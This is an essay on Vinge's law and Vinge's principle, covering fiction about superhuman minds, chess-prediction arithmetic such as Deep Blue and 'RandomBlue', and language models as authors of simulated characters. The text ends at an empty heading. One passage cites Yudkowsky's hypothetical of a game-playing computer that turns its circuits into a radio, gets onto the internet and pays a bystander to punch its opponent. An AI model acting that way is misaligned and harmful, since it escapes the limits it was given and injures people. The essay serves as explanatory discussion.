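# Vinge's principle: can an author, human or machine, write a character smarter than itself?

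## The rejected story and the rule named after Vinge

Vinge's law is a rule of thumb that a fictional character cannot be significantly smarter than its author. Vinge's principle, a companion rule about prediction, holds that you cannot foresee exactly what an agent smarter than you will do, though you may foresee that it will succeed. Both are named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, gave both rules their present wording. For decades the law mattered mainly to novelists and their editors, but it now also applies to language models, which people often ask to write the words of experts, geniuses and machines cleverer than any human.

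### Campbell's letter

Vinge was in his early twenties when he sold "Bookworm, Run!" to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*), which published it in 1966. *New Worlds* had already published his story "Apartness" in June 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, but "Bookworm, Run!" was his first sale in the United States, as he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview. Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have raised to about human intelligence and whose brain has a wireless link to an enormous database. Norman accidentally gets into the United States government's main files. He uses them to break out of the facility where he lives, then works out from scattered facts that there are Soviet spies in the town and who they are.

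An author can write a chimpanzee with human intelligence because the author has human intelligence too. The obvious next story was about the first human to receive the same treatment as the chimpanzee. Vinge considered this the "important" story but never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described the rejection in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and *Vinge's Law* reprints the passage on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang dates the rejection to the 1960s. James Wallace Harris, who blogs at Classics of Science Fiction, calls the rejected story a proposed sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", a claim Vinge himself did not make. Vinge quoted only the opening of the letter,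 so readers have to look for Campbell's reasons in what he wrote to other authors.

Vinge's practical conclusion was to keep supermen offstage, or to show them only as children or in disguise. In "Bookworm, Run!" he had simply extended a technology in a straight line and arrived at something he could not describe. He concluded that the same thing would happen to any writer who imagined intelligences greater than our own. At that point, he wrote, human history reaches "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation from the present breaks down. He compared the problem to predicting television, which a bright man like Mark Twain could have done but a dog never could.

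Vinge began using the word "singularity" well after he received the letter. He told Blaschke that he first used it in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He put it into print the following January in the magazine *Omni*. Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes that piece, in which Vinge already described human history reaching "a kind of singularity" and the world passing beyond our understanding. Only the image differs from the 1987 passage. In *Omni* he compared the transition to the inside of a black hole, and in 1987 he wrote of a place where extrapolation fails. So when Vinge described the rejection in that book, he already had a theory that it could illustrate. He may have remembered the letter exactly, but he made the link to the singularity himself, and the two sentences he quoted from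 Campbell are about a story and who could write it.

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, returned to the writers' difficulty and claimed that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay faithful to science, had perhaps been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished two senses of "smarter". He called a mind that only thinks faster than ours weakly superhuman, and said strong superhumanity would be something more. To illustrate the difference, he used the dog again, asking whether a dog whose mind ran enormously fast would ever arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. Campbell's verdict has most force against the strong kind, because an author with enough patience could in principle think every thought of a character who is only faster.

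### The two rules

Yudkowsky states the law as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." To know how such a character would really think, you would have to be that smart yourself. He includes "significantly" because he grants that authors can write characters somewhat smarter than themselves by planning ahead and arranging the story in the character's favour, though he thinks these devices have limits.

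Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the rule about prediction to domains too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can learn to play it perfectly and a genius can do no better. The rule does apply to chess, because if you could predict every move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was about to make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. You can still predict the result, though. The more you come to trust a player's strength, the surer you are that it will win, even as you grow less sure of its next move. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

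The law follows from the principle if writing down a character's decisions amounts to predicting them. Under the principle, a novelist with no special gifts can still report that the heroine won over a hostile council in an afternoon, but will have trouble writing the speech she gave.

Yudkowsky mainly applies the principle outside fiction, to the design of machines that build other machines. Suppose a program is about to write a more capable successor, or rewrite its own code, and must decide whether to approve the new design. By Vinge's principle, it cannot list what the successor will see, what internal state it will then be in and what it will do, because a program that could do so would already be as capable as the successor. This rules out approving the design through statements of the form "when the successor sees this, it will do that". The program may still be able to show that "whatever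 the successor sees, and whatever it then does, the action will be one that it had good grounds to expect would serve the goal". In logic, "whatever" and "for every" are quantifiers, and Arbital's version of the requirement is that the successor's observations, thoughts and actions should appear only inside quantifiers. The requirement comes from the theory of tiling agents, which studies agents that pass their goals on to successors as a tile repeats its pattern across a floor. Like a novelist writing a smarter character, the program has to vouch for the outcome without being able to work out the steps that lead to it, but more is at stake.

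### What exactly can nobody write?

Campbell's two sentences can carry at least three different claims, and people who argue about the letter often have different ones in mind:

- An author cannot work out what the superior mind would do.
- An author cannot make such a mind convincing to readers.
- An author cannot convey what it is like to be such a mind.

Yudkowsky's law and Chiang's discussion are both mostly about working out what the character would do. Chiang treats the rejection as one case of the difficulty of imagining a superintelligent person's actions. Harris takes the letter to be about experience, and reasons that we cannot describe being superintelligent because none of us knows what it is like. SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence* covers both problems, observing that surprisingly little science fiction gives a good idea of what the workings of a superior intelligence would "feel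 like or even look like".

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A novelist who copies a grandmaster's published game into a chess scene gets every move right but may have no idea how it felt to find them. Readers may accept a plan that would fail in an hour, because they are no better placed than the author to see the flaw. They may also reject a sound plan that the author has explained badly. Since a plan's quality doesn't depend on whether readers find it convincing, success with readers is weak evidence that an author has thought like a superior mind.

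This matters for the best-known objection to Campbell, that his own magazine was full of supermen. Harris calls the reasoning behind the rejection silly. He points out that Campbell published stories about space travel long before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. Campbell had also already printed *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about a persecuted race of telepaths, and many other tales of superhuman intelligence. The comparison with space travel is the weaker half of Harris's case, because a story can include a spaceship without its engineering drawings, whereas showing a character's brilliant argument requires writing out the argument.

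*Slan* is a better case. When van Vogt proposed a novel from the point of view of a higher kind of human, Campbell told him that it could not be done. Some twenty-five years later, Campbell recalled his reason in a letter to another writer, which the critic Alexei Panshin quotes in *Man Beyond Man*. He had believed that only a superman could tell a superman's story from the inside, and he admitted that van Vogt had "proved me 100% wrong". That dates the admission to the mid-1960s, close to the time when he was turning Vinge down. He seems to have seen no contradiction, and a letter he wrote to Clifford Simak suggests why. In it he said that the superman "can't be fully portrayed", but that a superhuman child has to pass through the human level on the way up. A writer can win the reader's trust and sympathy at that stage and keep them as the character develops further. Van Vogt's hero, Jommy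 Cross, is nine years old and running for his life when the book opens.

Of the three claims, *Slan* is evidence mainly against the one about convincing readers. *Astounding* serialised it from September to December 1940, and by Panshin's account it was by far the best-liked story in the magazine that year. Some fans called their shared houses "Slan Shack". The young critic Damon Knight, however, attacked a favourite van Vogt plot device, which *Slan* also uses, for its "utter and imbecilic pointlessness". The novel has almost nothing to offer on working out what a superior mind would do, because van Vogt simply decides that Jommy is right. As Panshin describes it, Jommy repeatedly reaches a conclusion on little or no evidence, the story moves on without discussing how, and he turns out to be correct. As for experience, the reader does see the world from inside Jommy's head, but for much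 of the book he is a frightened and ignorant boy, and Campbell thought an ordinary writer could manage that part of a superman's life.

Panshin would dispute some of this. He argues that van Vogt had dropped the old picture of the superman as a being wholly beyond us, and saw superiority as a matter of degree, on a scale that includes ordinary people. Harris similarly asks for only slight improvements on present-day humans. He cites Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man into a genius within the limits of known human ability. Both may be right about what makes good fiction, and neither view conflicts with Vinge's law, which rules out only characters *significantly* smarter than their authors.

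### When a program writes the character

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A whole essay comes out of this loop one token at a time. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a text is

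P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people in the case of early systems, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. At this stage, predictions are scored only on how well they match what somebody wrote, not on truth or cleverness. Companies later give their models further training, some of which rewards correct answers, but the comparison with human authors is based on the initial training to imitate text.

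To predict a text well, a model has to take account of who is supposed to be writing it. A letter home from an unhappy ten-year-old at boarding school is likely to continue in short sentences with misspellings, while a court judgment is likely to continue the way a judge would write. The child and the judge are simulated characters, meaning the speakers or writers whose words the model produces, as distinct from the model itself. The helpful assistant in a chat program is also a simulated character, since developers train and instruct the model to continue each conversation as such an assistant would. Because the character is distinct from the model, bad spelling in the child's letter is not evidence that the model cannot spell, nor is a simulated professor's assurance evidence that the physics is right.

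Vinge's law compares a character with its author, and the author here could be either the model, whose calculations produce every word, or the training writers, the people whose texts it learned to imitate. A human novelist also learns from other people's books, but nobody credits those books' writers with her characters. The case for crediting the training writers is stronger, because the first stage of training rewards the model only for writing what they would have written.

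The choice matters because the two candidates can differ greatly in ability. A small model whose training texts include Einstein's papers may, when asked to continue one, catch the tone but get the equations wrong, because it can't do the physics that the training writers could. A much larger model might be able to solve problems in relativity. But if it is given the first half of an essay by a physicist of 1890 on how light crosses empty space, the best prediction is a second half that discusses the ether, the invisible medium that most physicists of the time believed in. Here the character knows less than the model, and the training has worked as intended.

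So the law sets two limits, depending on who counts as the author. If the model is the author, no simulated character can be significantly smarter than the model. That limit is hard to escape, since the character has no other source of thought, but a better model raises it, and the law leaves open how capable a model can become. If the people who wrote the training texts are the author, no simulated character can be significantly smarter than they are. If that were true, a bigger machine trained in the same way would not help. But this second limit doesn't follow from the definition of a language model. It is a claim about what a program can gain from imitation, and an experiment could refute it.

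The claim is also less precise than it looks, because "the people who wrote the training texts" could mean the typical writer, the best one, or all of them pooled. A simulated adviser that knows both Hungarian contract law and the diseases of tropical fish may know more than any one of those writers, even if all its thoughts already appear in the training texts.

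## Why you cannot predict a better chess player move by move

Chess is a good test of Vinge's principle because both players see every piece and know every rule. If you can't tell what a stronger opponent will do next, it is mainly because you haven't worked out where the position leads. The usual example of the stronger player is Deep Blue. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996, then won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. It examined 200 million positions a second and scored them with an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a number for how promising it is.

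### The copying argument

Suppose an ordinary club player claims to know exactly what Deep Blue would do in any position. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the reason to doubt this, which can be set out in four steps:

1. On each turn, the club player asks himself what Deep Blue would play here.
2. By assumption his answer is always right, and he plays that move.
3. Every move he makes is therefore the one Deep Blue would have made, so he gets the results that Deep Blue would have got.
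4. Deep Blue can beat the world champion and he can't, so the assumption is false.

This argument shows only that the club player's mistakes must hurt his results over many games, because otherwise he would be as strong as Deep Blue. It doesn't establish how often he will be wrong, or that he will be wrong in any particular position. When Deep Blue has only one legal move, for example, he will predict it correctly.

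Deep Blue's programmers were in the same situation. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting its exact moves. But they knew how it chose them, and that it would try to win. The argument holds even if Deep Blue didn't think as people do. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Even if he is right, anyone who could predict all its moves could have beaten him by playing them.

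### What stays predictable

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what a weak player can mean by saying that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the world title. If you asked the weak player to predict either man's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so his answer would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes his prediction of who will win, but not his predictions of their moves.

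Chess ratings express the same kind of knowledge in numbers. The Elo system calculates ratings from results alone, without looking at a single move. If the stronger player's rating is higher by d points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Stockfish 17, a recent chess program, has a rating of 3640 according to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* Against it, a club player with a rating of 2000 should expect about one point in 12,600 games. The exact figure means little, since people and top programs rarely play each other in rated games, but it is a very confident forecast from someone who may have no idea how Stockfish will open.

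So Vinge's principle still allows us to know some things about minds smarter than ours, as Arbital explicitly says. You may even learn something about such a mind without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer who saw superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. Readers of his post objected that this is unremarkable. One pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair, and it means that a predictable outcome is evidence that something is steering towards it, but not evidence of intelligence. However,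 the thermostat is hard to predict only because you don't know the weather. Once you can read the room's temperature, you know whether the heating will be on. The passenger could likewise predict many of the turns with a street map. In chess, you can see the whole board and still can't predict Deep Blue's move.

Another reader brought up pinball, where the ball's path is unpredictable but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A third replied that if you knew the chances of each bounce, you could calculate where the ball would finish. But guesses about Kasparov's individual moves, however good, would not let you predict the result of his game unless you also knew that he was trying to win.

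### RandomBlue

Yudkowsky makes that last point precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your probabilities must be well calibrated, meaning that Deep Blue plays the moves you give a 30 per cent chance 30 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is easy. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5 per cent, you are perfectly calibrated, but you have no idea which move Deep Blue is more likely to play.

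Take a position with three possible moves, to which you give 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Suppose that Deep Blue's actual move keeps a 90 per cent chance of winning and that either of the others leaves only 50 per cent. Deep Blue and RandomBlue both choose the first move with probability 0.5, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.2, as far as you can tell, so the chance that they agree is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

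RandomBlue's average chance of winning is therefore 0.38 × 90 + 0.62 × 50 = 65.2 per cent. Always playing your top guess, which is right half the time, would give you a better average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent, but this is still below Deep Blue's 90 per cent.

The gap grows because a game contains many such positions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every miss cuts whatever chance is left to five ninths, as the first miss cuts 90 to 50, and that misses in different positions are independent. A player who matches Deep Blue with probability m at each of n critical moves then has an average winning chance, in per cent, of

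90 × (m + (1 − m) × 5/9)ⁿ

| Critical moves | RandomBlue | Always the top guess | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 54.4 | 90 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 25.6 | 90 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 90 |

Wrong moves do less harm in real games, because opponents make mistakes too and many positions offer several decent moves. If the wrong moves in the example left an 88 per cent chance of winning instead of 50, RandomBlue would average 88.8 per cent on that turn, which is hardly any loss. The damage comes from positions where one move is much better than the rest and you can't tell which.

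Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes a forerunner of RandomBlue that drew its moves at random, using his own guesses about how likely Kasparov was to play each one. He said that it would sometimes play dreadful moves that Kasparov never would, such as opening by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares. Commenters objected that if he was sure Kasparov would never play this move, he should have given it a probability of zero, so that it could never be drawn. They were right about that move, but in a complicated position a weak player can't tell which of the strange-looking moves are blunders and which one is brilliant. He has to give them all a little probability, and a random draw among them will mostly pick blunders.

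One commenter proposed building the same kind of player from Kasparov's guesses about his own moves, and expected it to be extremely strong. If Kasparov had solved chess, he would assign 100 per cent probability to the right move each time, so choosing moves at random according to his guesses would not weaken the player. The strength of an imitation therefore depends on how good the guesses are and how the player uses them.

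The comparison also shows that a forecast for each move doesn't contain everything you believe about the game. On any given turn, your probabilities for Deep Blue and RandomBlue are identical, yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to blunder. If you could follow every possible game to its end, you could calculate the result from the moves. You can't, so your trust in Deep Blue's strength adds information. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Stockfish. A surprising move from a stronger player suggests that the move has consequences you had missed.

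A surprising move from Deep Blue should therefore make you less hopeful of winning, because Deep Blue plays a move only when it rates it above every alternative, including the one you thought best. A surprising move from RandomBlue should make you more hopeful, because it may have picked a bad move at random.

In 1997 Kasparov may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a surprise of this kind. For the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Foo (2014) interviewed Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers. Near the end of the first game, which Deep Blue was losing, the program was about to play the move that would delay defeat longest, but at the last second it switched to a terrible one. Campbell said that a bug had made it play at random, so for one move Kasparov was facing something like RandomBlue. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, relays the writer Nate Silver's view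 that Kasparov took the odd move for "a sign of superior intelligence". In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position that he could have drawn. Campbell thinks, though he admits he can't confirm it, that Kasparov assumed such a strong machine would never have allowed a draw.

Kasparov denied, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the bug had affected him. By Greengard's account, Kasparov set a trap in the second game that computers usually fell into, but Deep Blue avoided it with an excellent move. Kasparov then gave the machine the benefit of the doubt and missed its later mistake. In both versions, he trusted Deep Blue's strength too much when judging a particular move. You can't tell from surprise alone whether an opponent is better than you, since a random player's moves are surprising too. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a program may surprise people merely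 because it searches where they don't look, even if it is less competent than they are.

### Where the argument gives out

The copying argument does not apply to noughts and crosses, which Vinge's principle already excludes. You may not be able to predict which corner a perfect opponent will take, but a wrong guess does no harm because you can still draw. This exclusion holds only if the game is closed, meaning the players can do nothing except make moves in it. Perfect knowledge of noughts and crosses would not help you foresee Yudkowsky's example of a computer that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

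A reader commenting on Arbital's statement of the principle raised another objection, that you could predict Deep Blue by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. Arizona State University's *Brilliant move* recounts that Alan Turing designed an early chess algorithm for people to carry out by hand, since the computers of his day weren't powerful enough to run it. Working through one second of Deep Blue's calculations by hand would take you about 380 years at one position a minute, without sleep. If you did finish, you would also be able to play as well as Deep Blue, as the copying argument implies. The principle therefore holds if "smarter" means playing better within the time allowed. If it means having abilities that no amount of time could give you, Deep Blue may not qualify, and it is superhuman only in Vinge's weaker sense of being faster.

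The principle also allows considerable partial imitation. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, has built a model that gives a probability to every legal move at each turn, as RandomBlue would need. According to his *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), the model uses the values that strong chess programs give to the moves and a few numbers describing the player's skill. His *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) adds that the basic model always gives the best move the highest probability, which might be well over half for a world champion but only 25 per cent for a beginner. So you can expect to match a champion on most moves if you use a program stronger than the champion to find the best ones. A beginner is harder to match because there are so many ways to go wrong, but failing to foresee a beginner's blunders doesn't make a strong player play any worse.

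How you use imperfect guesses also matters, as in the earlier comparison between the top guess, at 70 per cent, and RandomBlue, at 65.2. Trained chess models can also shift towards using their top guess. At a low sampling temperature, they almost always pick the move to which they assign the highest probability.

The stronger player is not always right, although the worked example assumed so. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, was far better than any human. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that it lost to Stockfish in 5 of 600 games with white and 19 of 600 with black. In some positions, then, a weaker player might see something that a stronger one misses. The copying argument only rules out a weaker player being able to do this often enough to close the gap.

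### Finding a move and checking one

To predict a good move, you have to find it yourself, which can be much harder than recognising it when someone shows it to you. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take you some time, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, you can check the answer in a minute with a pencil. Similarly, a reader can often check each line of a mathematical proof that she could never have invented.

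People who study AlphaZero's games are often in this position. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, experts could understand most of its moves, and many of the strange ones made sense after they played out a few variations. They couldn't necessarily say why AlphaZero preferred a move to the closest alternative, but they could explain why it was worth considering. Checking can also expose a stronger player's mistakes. *Generalisation Isn't Actually That Important* describes a position in which a superhuman engine recommended a supposedly winning line. Stepping through the line move by move soon showed that it led only to a draw, because the engine's extra material was useless.

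A reliable check makes it worthwhile to try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, which the check can then identify. The same method would improve RandomBlue. Suppose that it draws five times from your guesses and that you can recognise Deep Blue's move if it turns up. Moves to which you gave 50, 30 and 20 per cent will appear at least once with probabilities of about 97, 83 and 67 per cent. Weighting these by how often each move is Deep Blue's gives an 87 per cent chance that Deep Blue's move turns up. RandomBlue's average chance of winning then rises from 65.2 to 84.7 per cent, even though your guesses are no better than before.

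In chess, however, nearly all the difficulty lies in judging the moves. Most positions have only a few dozen legal moves, so if you could reliably recognise the best one, you could look at them all and would already play as well as Deep Blue. Repeated attempts help most when there are too many possible answers to list but each one is easy to check, as when finding the factors of a large number.

The test also has to be strict. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and your check passes every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only about one in six of the answers that pass will be right, and more attempts will not improve that proportion. With some ideas, you may not be able to check anything in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to people in the eleventh century, who could not tell from it that the design was a good way to cool a house.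 They could test the result by running the machine, but someone would have to build it first.

Expert judgement may fail in the same way. While the program AlphaGo was beating a top professional at the board game Go, Yudkowsky suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that a superhuman player's games might look evenly matched to human experts until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note saying that this had at least partly invalidated the claim.

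Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have found its best moves themselves during a game. But with advice from grandmasters, they wrote a formula that scored positions, though imperfectly, and the machine applied it 200 million times a second.

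## How novelists keep superhuman minds out of sight

A novelist can report that a character had a brilliant idea without telling the reader what it was. She also decides who wins, whereas a chess program has to play its moves on the board, where a better player can exploit the bad ones. Most novels about superhuman intelligence rely on some omission of this kind, and much of the craft is in giving readers a reason to accept it.

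In an essay for Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang describes J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) as generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Western thinkers had long ranked plants, animals, humans and angels in a Great Chain of Being, but nobody expected anything to move up it. Darwin described evolution as branching without a goal, but most people came to picture it as a line. If humanity was one point on that line, there could be others further along. Francis Galton and Alfred Binet then tried to measure intelligence, Binet with a questionnaire for children in 1905. Six years later, Beresford imagined a child far more intelligent than anyone else.

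### A witness who cannot follow

Victor Stott, the Wonder of the title, is the son of a famous cricketer. Before he is five, he reads a large dictionary in two days and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in three weeks, in the library of a landowner named Henry Challis. He then talks for six hours. This is where the book should show superior thought if it does so anywhere, but Beresford quotes only six words of Victor's verdict on the encyclopaedia: "So elementary ... inchoate ... a disjunctive ... patchwork".

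Beresford then leaves the reader no way to learn the rest. Challis understood perhaps a tenth of it and let himself forget even that, because it frightened him. His secretary, Lewes, was too busy objecting to listen properly. The narrator, a journalist, wasn't there. He had once hoped to write a true history of Victor's mind, but Challis told him that no man living was clever enough and suggested that the narrator describe the boy only as he himself had known him. Campbell gave the same verdict on Vinge's story half a century later, but unlike Campbell, Challis also explained how the book could be written.

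Readers do get to check Victor's thinking when the local education committee examines him. A headmaster asks for the square root of 226, probably meaning to say 225, and Victor answers 15.03329. Nobody in the room can verify this without pencil and paper. The root is 15.0332964 to seven places, so Victor has dropped the digits after the fifth decimal instead of rounding to 15.03330. He does the same when he converts 19¼ pence into shillings. Beresford could have looked up Victor's other answers, which include the atomic weight of uranium and the Greek wording of a verse in Luke. An educated adult with a library and an afternoon could have produced all of these answers. They are astonishing only because a five-year-old gives them without pausing, so they belong to what Vinge later called weak superhumanity.

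For stronger evidence of Victor's intelligence, readers depend on the narrator's notes. He reports Victor as saying that pure deduction from a single premise is an act of creation outside the scope of human reasoning, then adds that he doubts he took the words down correctly. Readers can therefore credit Victor if the remark seems profound and blame the notes if it seems empty. This makes Victor more convincing, but it also prevents readers from catching him in a mistake. Lewes suspects that the boy is only pretending to read, and that his air of genius comes from Lewes's and Challis's own preconceptions. Beresford clearly means Lewes to be wrong, but readers have little more evidence than Lewes does.

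The narrator promises to give the substance of the six-hour talk at the end of the book, but he mostly gives Challis's reason for fearing it. Challis had "glimpsed a finality", a state in which people know everything and have no reason left to act. Chiang doesn't believe that knowledge will run out this way, and doubts that any scientist does. So when Beresford reveals part of his prodigy's conclusion, a well-informed reader can reject it. But Chiang also calls the novel a work of horror, and the omission is probably right for horror. Readers can share Challis's fear of a theory they haven't heard, but they might find objections to it if they read it in full.

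Olaf Stapledon gave *Odd John* (1935) a journalist narrator too. Ewing (2023) points out in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* that this narrator calls himself "a very incompetent biographer" and tends to play down or excuse the murders and other crimes John and his companions commit. At one point he mentions something John told him "which it is better not to report". According to the BingeBooks commentary that quotes this passage, the novel can only "gesture towards" what John knows and perceives, because such knowledge is beyond our capacity to embody. That may be true of John's thoughts, but here Stapledon suggests depths by having the narrator suppress a disturbing incident that he is intelligent enough to report.

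John's own remarks carry some of the same risk as Victor's. At five he gives up mathematics, explaining, "I know all there is in that game." Mathematicians are still discovering new facts about whole numbers, and readers can't tell from the novel whether John had found them all or Stapledon had underestimated the subject.

### Ending the story in time

Victor drowns in a village pond when he is about seven. The jury calls it an accident, but the narrator is sure somebody pushed him in and held him down. Chiang observes that Beresford avoids depicting the inconceivable this way, although Chiang isn't certain such a detached child would ever have done much. Killing the character, he writes, "offers a solution to the narrative problem", and other authors adopted it. In Edmond Hamilton's story "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's novel *Seeds of Life*, accelerated evolution gives a man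 a superhuman mind and the ambition to conquer humanity, but each man dies or degenerates before he can try.

If a superhuman character dies early, readers can't call his plans stupid, since he never carries them out. But his death is hard to explain, because under Vinge's principle we should expect a smarter agent to succeed. Challis had warned Victor that ordinary people might fall back on brute force, and Victor did nothing about it. If Victor wanted to live, his death is evidence that he wasn't as clever as Beresford wants us to think. Beresford accounts for this by having Victor's mind develop in only one direction. Challis says Victor has a mathematician's imagination and none of a poet's, so he can't understand people's weaknesses. This makes the death believable, but it also makes Victor worse than an ordinary child at understanding people, which matters a great deal.

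Stapledon may have noticed the problem. His narrator refers to Victor Stott as a real person, and Chiang finds it tempting to read *Odd John* as a deliberate reply to Beresford. When John meets a bully, he learns to fight. After interviewing an industrialist, he decides that wealth is the best route to independence. According to *Time*'s review of the novel, he also takes up burglary to pay for his private schemes, kills a policeman who catches him at it when he is nine, and later sells inventions. Readers can see that these steps serve his purposes, so they are better evidence of intelligence than Victor's silence. However, a bold and clever human could take them too. The inventions might have required more intelligence, but an author doesn't have to design an invention to write that a character sells one.

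In Stapledon's novel, the grown John searches by telepathy for others of his kind. Fantasy Literature lists those he finds: an aged madman in a Brighton asylum, an evil infant in the Outer Hebrides, a Frenchwoman named Jacqueline who was born in 1765, and an Egyptian named Adlan. Earlier superhumans preferred to stay hidden and made little difference to the world, which explains why it looks exactly like ours despite having contained superhumans since the eighteenth century. Chiang calls having them hide a "viable, if less interesting" way to depict what such a person would do.

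John and some of the others eventually start a colony on a remote island. Kratz (2019) recounts in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* that when the world powers discover the colony and prepare to invade, the colonists destroy themselves rather than go to war. Because they choose to die, their deaths count less against their intelligence than Victor's does. An agent that cares about something more than survival can get what it wants and still die. It is harder to judge whether the choice was wise, since John's values are supposed to be as far beyond the narrator as his reasoning is.

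John leaves behind what the narrator calls "an amazing document", which claims to tell the whole story of the cosmos. Stapledon needed only a clause to credit John with a superhuman work, and Ewing remarks that the same clause is a fair description of *Star Maker*, the novel Stapledon himself published next.

Fred Hoyle let the superior mind survive in *The Black Cloud* (1957) and instead killed off the characters who could have explained it. According to SF Encyclopedia, scientists try to take in the entire knowledge of an intelligent cloud in space, and the attempt kills them because human minds are too inflexible to cope.

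Chiang says that the technological singularity has largely replaced the biological superman in science fiction since Vinge's 1993 essay. An author writing about a single prodigy has to hide one mind while the rest of the world carries on as usual, but after a singularity the whole world is supposed to be beyond imagining. A writer who takes the idea seriously therefore has to end the story just before it or find a reason why some people can still live recognisable lives.

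### Vinge's list, and a galaxy with a ceiling

Vinge listed three ways to handle supermen: keep them offstage, show them as children, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or show them in disguise, as in Campbell's story "The Idealists". He added a fourth, the senile superman, which he had found amusing in an episode of the television series *Quark*. Vinge remarked that Campbell had never mentioned this one to him, which suggests that the other three may have come from Campbell.

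A superhuman character in disguise is easy to write. In Shiras's "In Hiding" (1948), which became part of *Children of the Atom*, an extremely intelligent boy protects himself by acting like any other child until someone finds him out. Anyone who can write an ordinary boy can write most of his behaviour. Shiras had to invent only the moments when the pretence slips, and she could choose moments she knew how to write. SF Encyclopedia calls the book "surprisingly plausible" about how superintelligence might show itself in action, so a few well-chosen slips seem to be enough to convince an informed reader.

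Senility serves the same purpose as the childhood that Campbell accepted, except that the author shows the superior mind in decline. Both devices reduce the amount of superior thought the author has to write, but nothing on the list helps the author write it.

In Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, which began with *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the highest physically possible intelligence falls as one approaches the centre of the galaxy, for machines as well as for living things. Vinge can therefore write about starships and a distant future, and still fill the inner regions with characters whose thoughts he can write. Greater minds can exist further out, where the story need not follow them.

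Readers of a story about the far future may wonder why the computers haven't overtaken everybody. An author who relies on death or disguise has to answer separately for each mind, but Vinge answers once, with a law of nature. Readers of science fiction are used to accepting an invented law if the author sticks to it. Vinge took Campbell's verdict as a fact about authors and doesn't claim to have thought beyond his own level. In the universe he invented, much the same limit applies to the characters.

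### Starting from below

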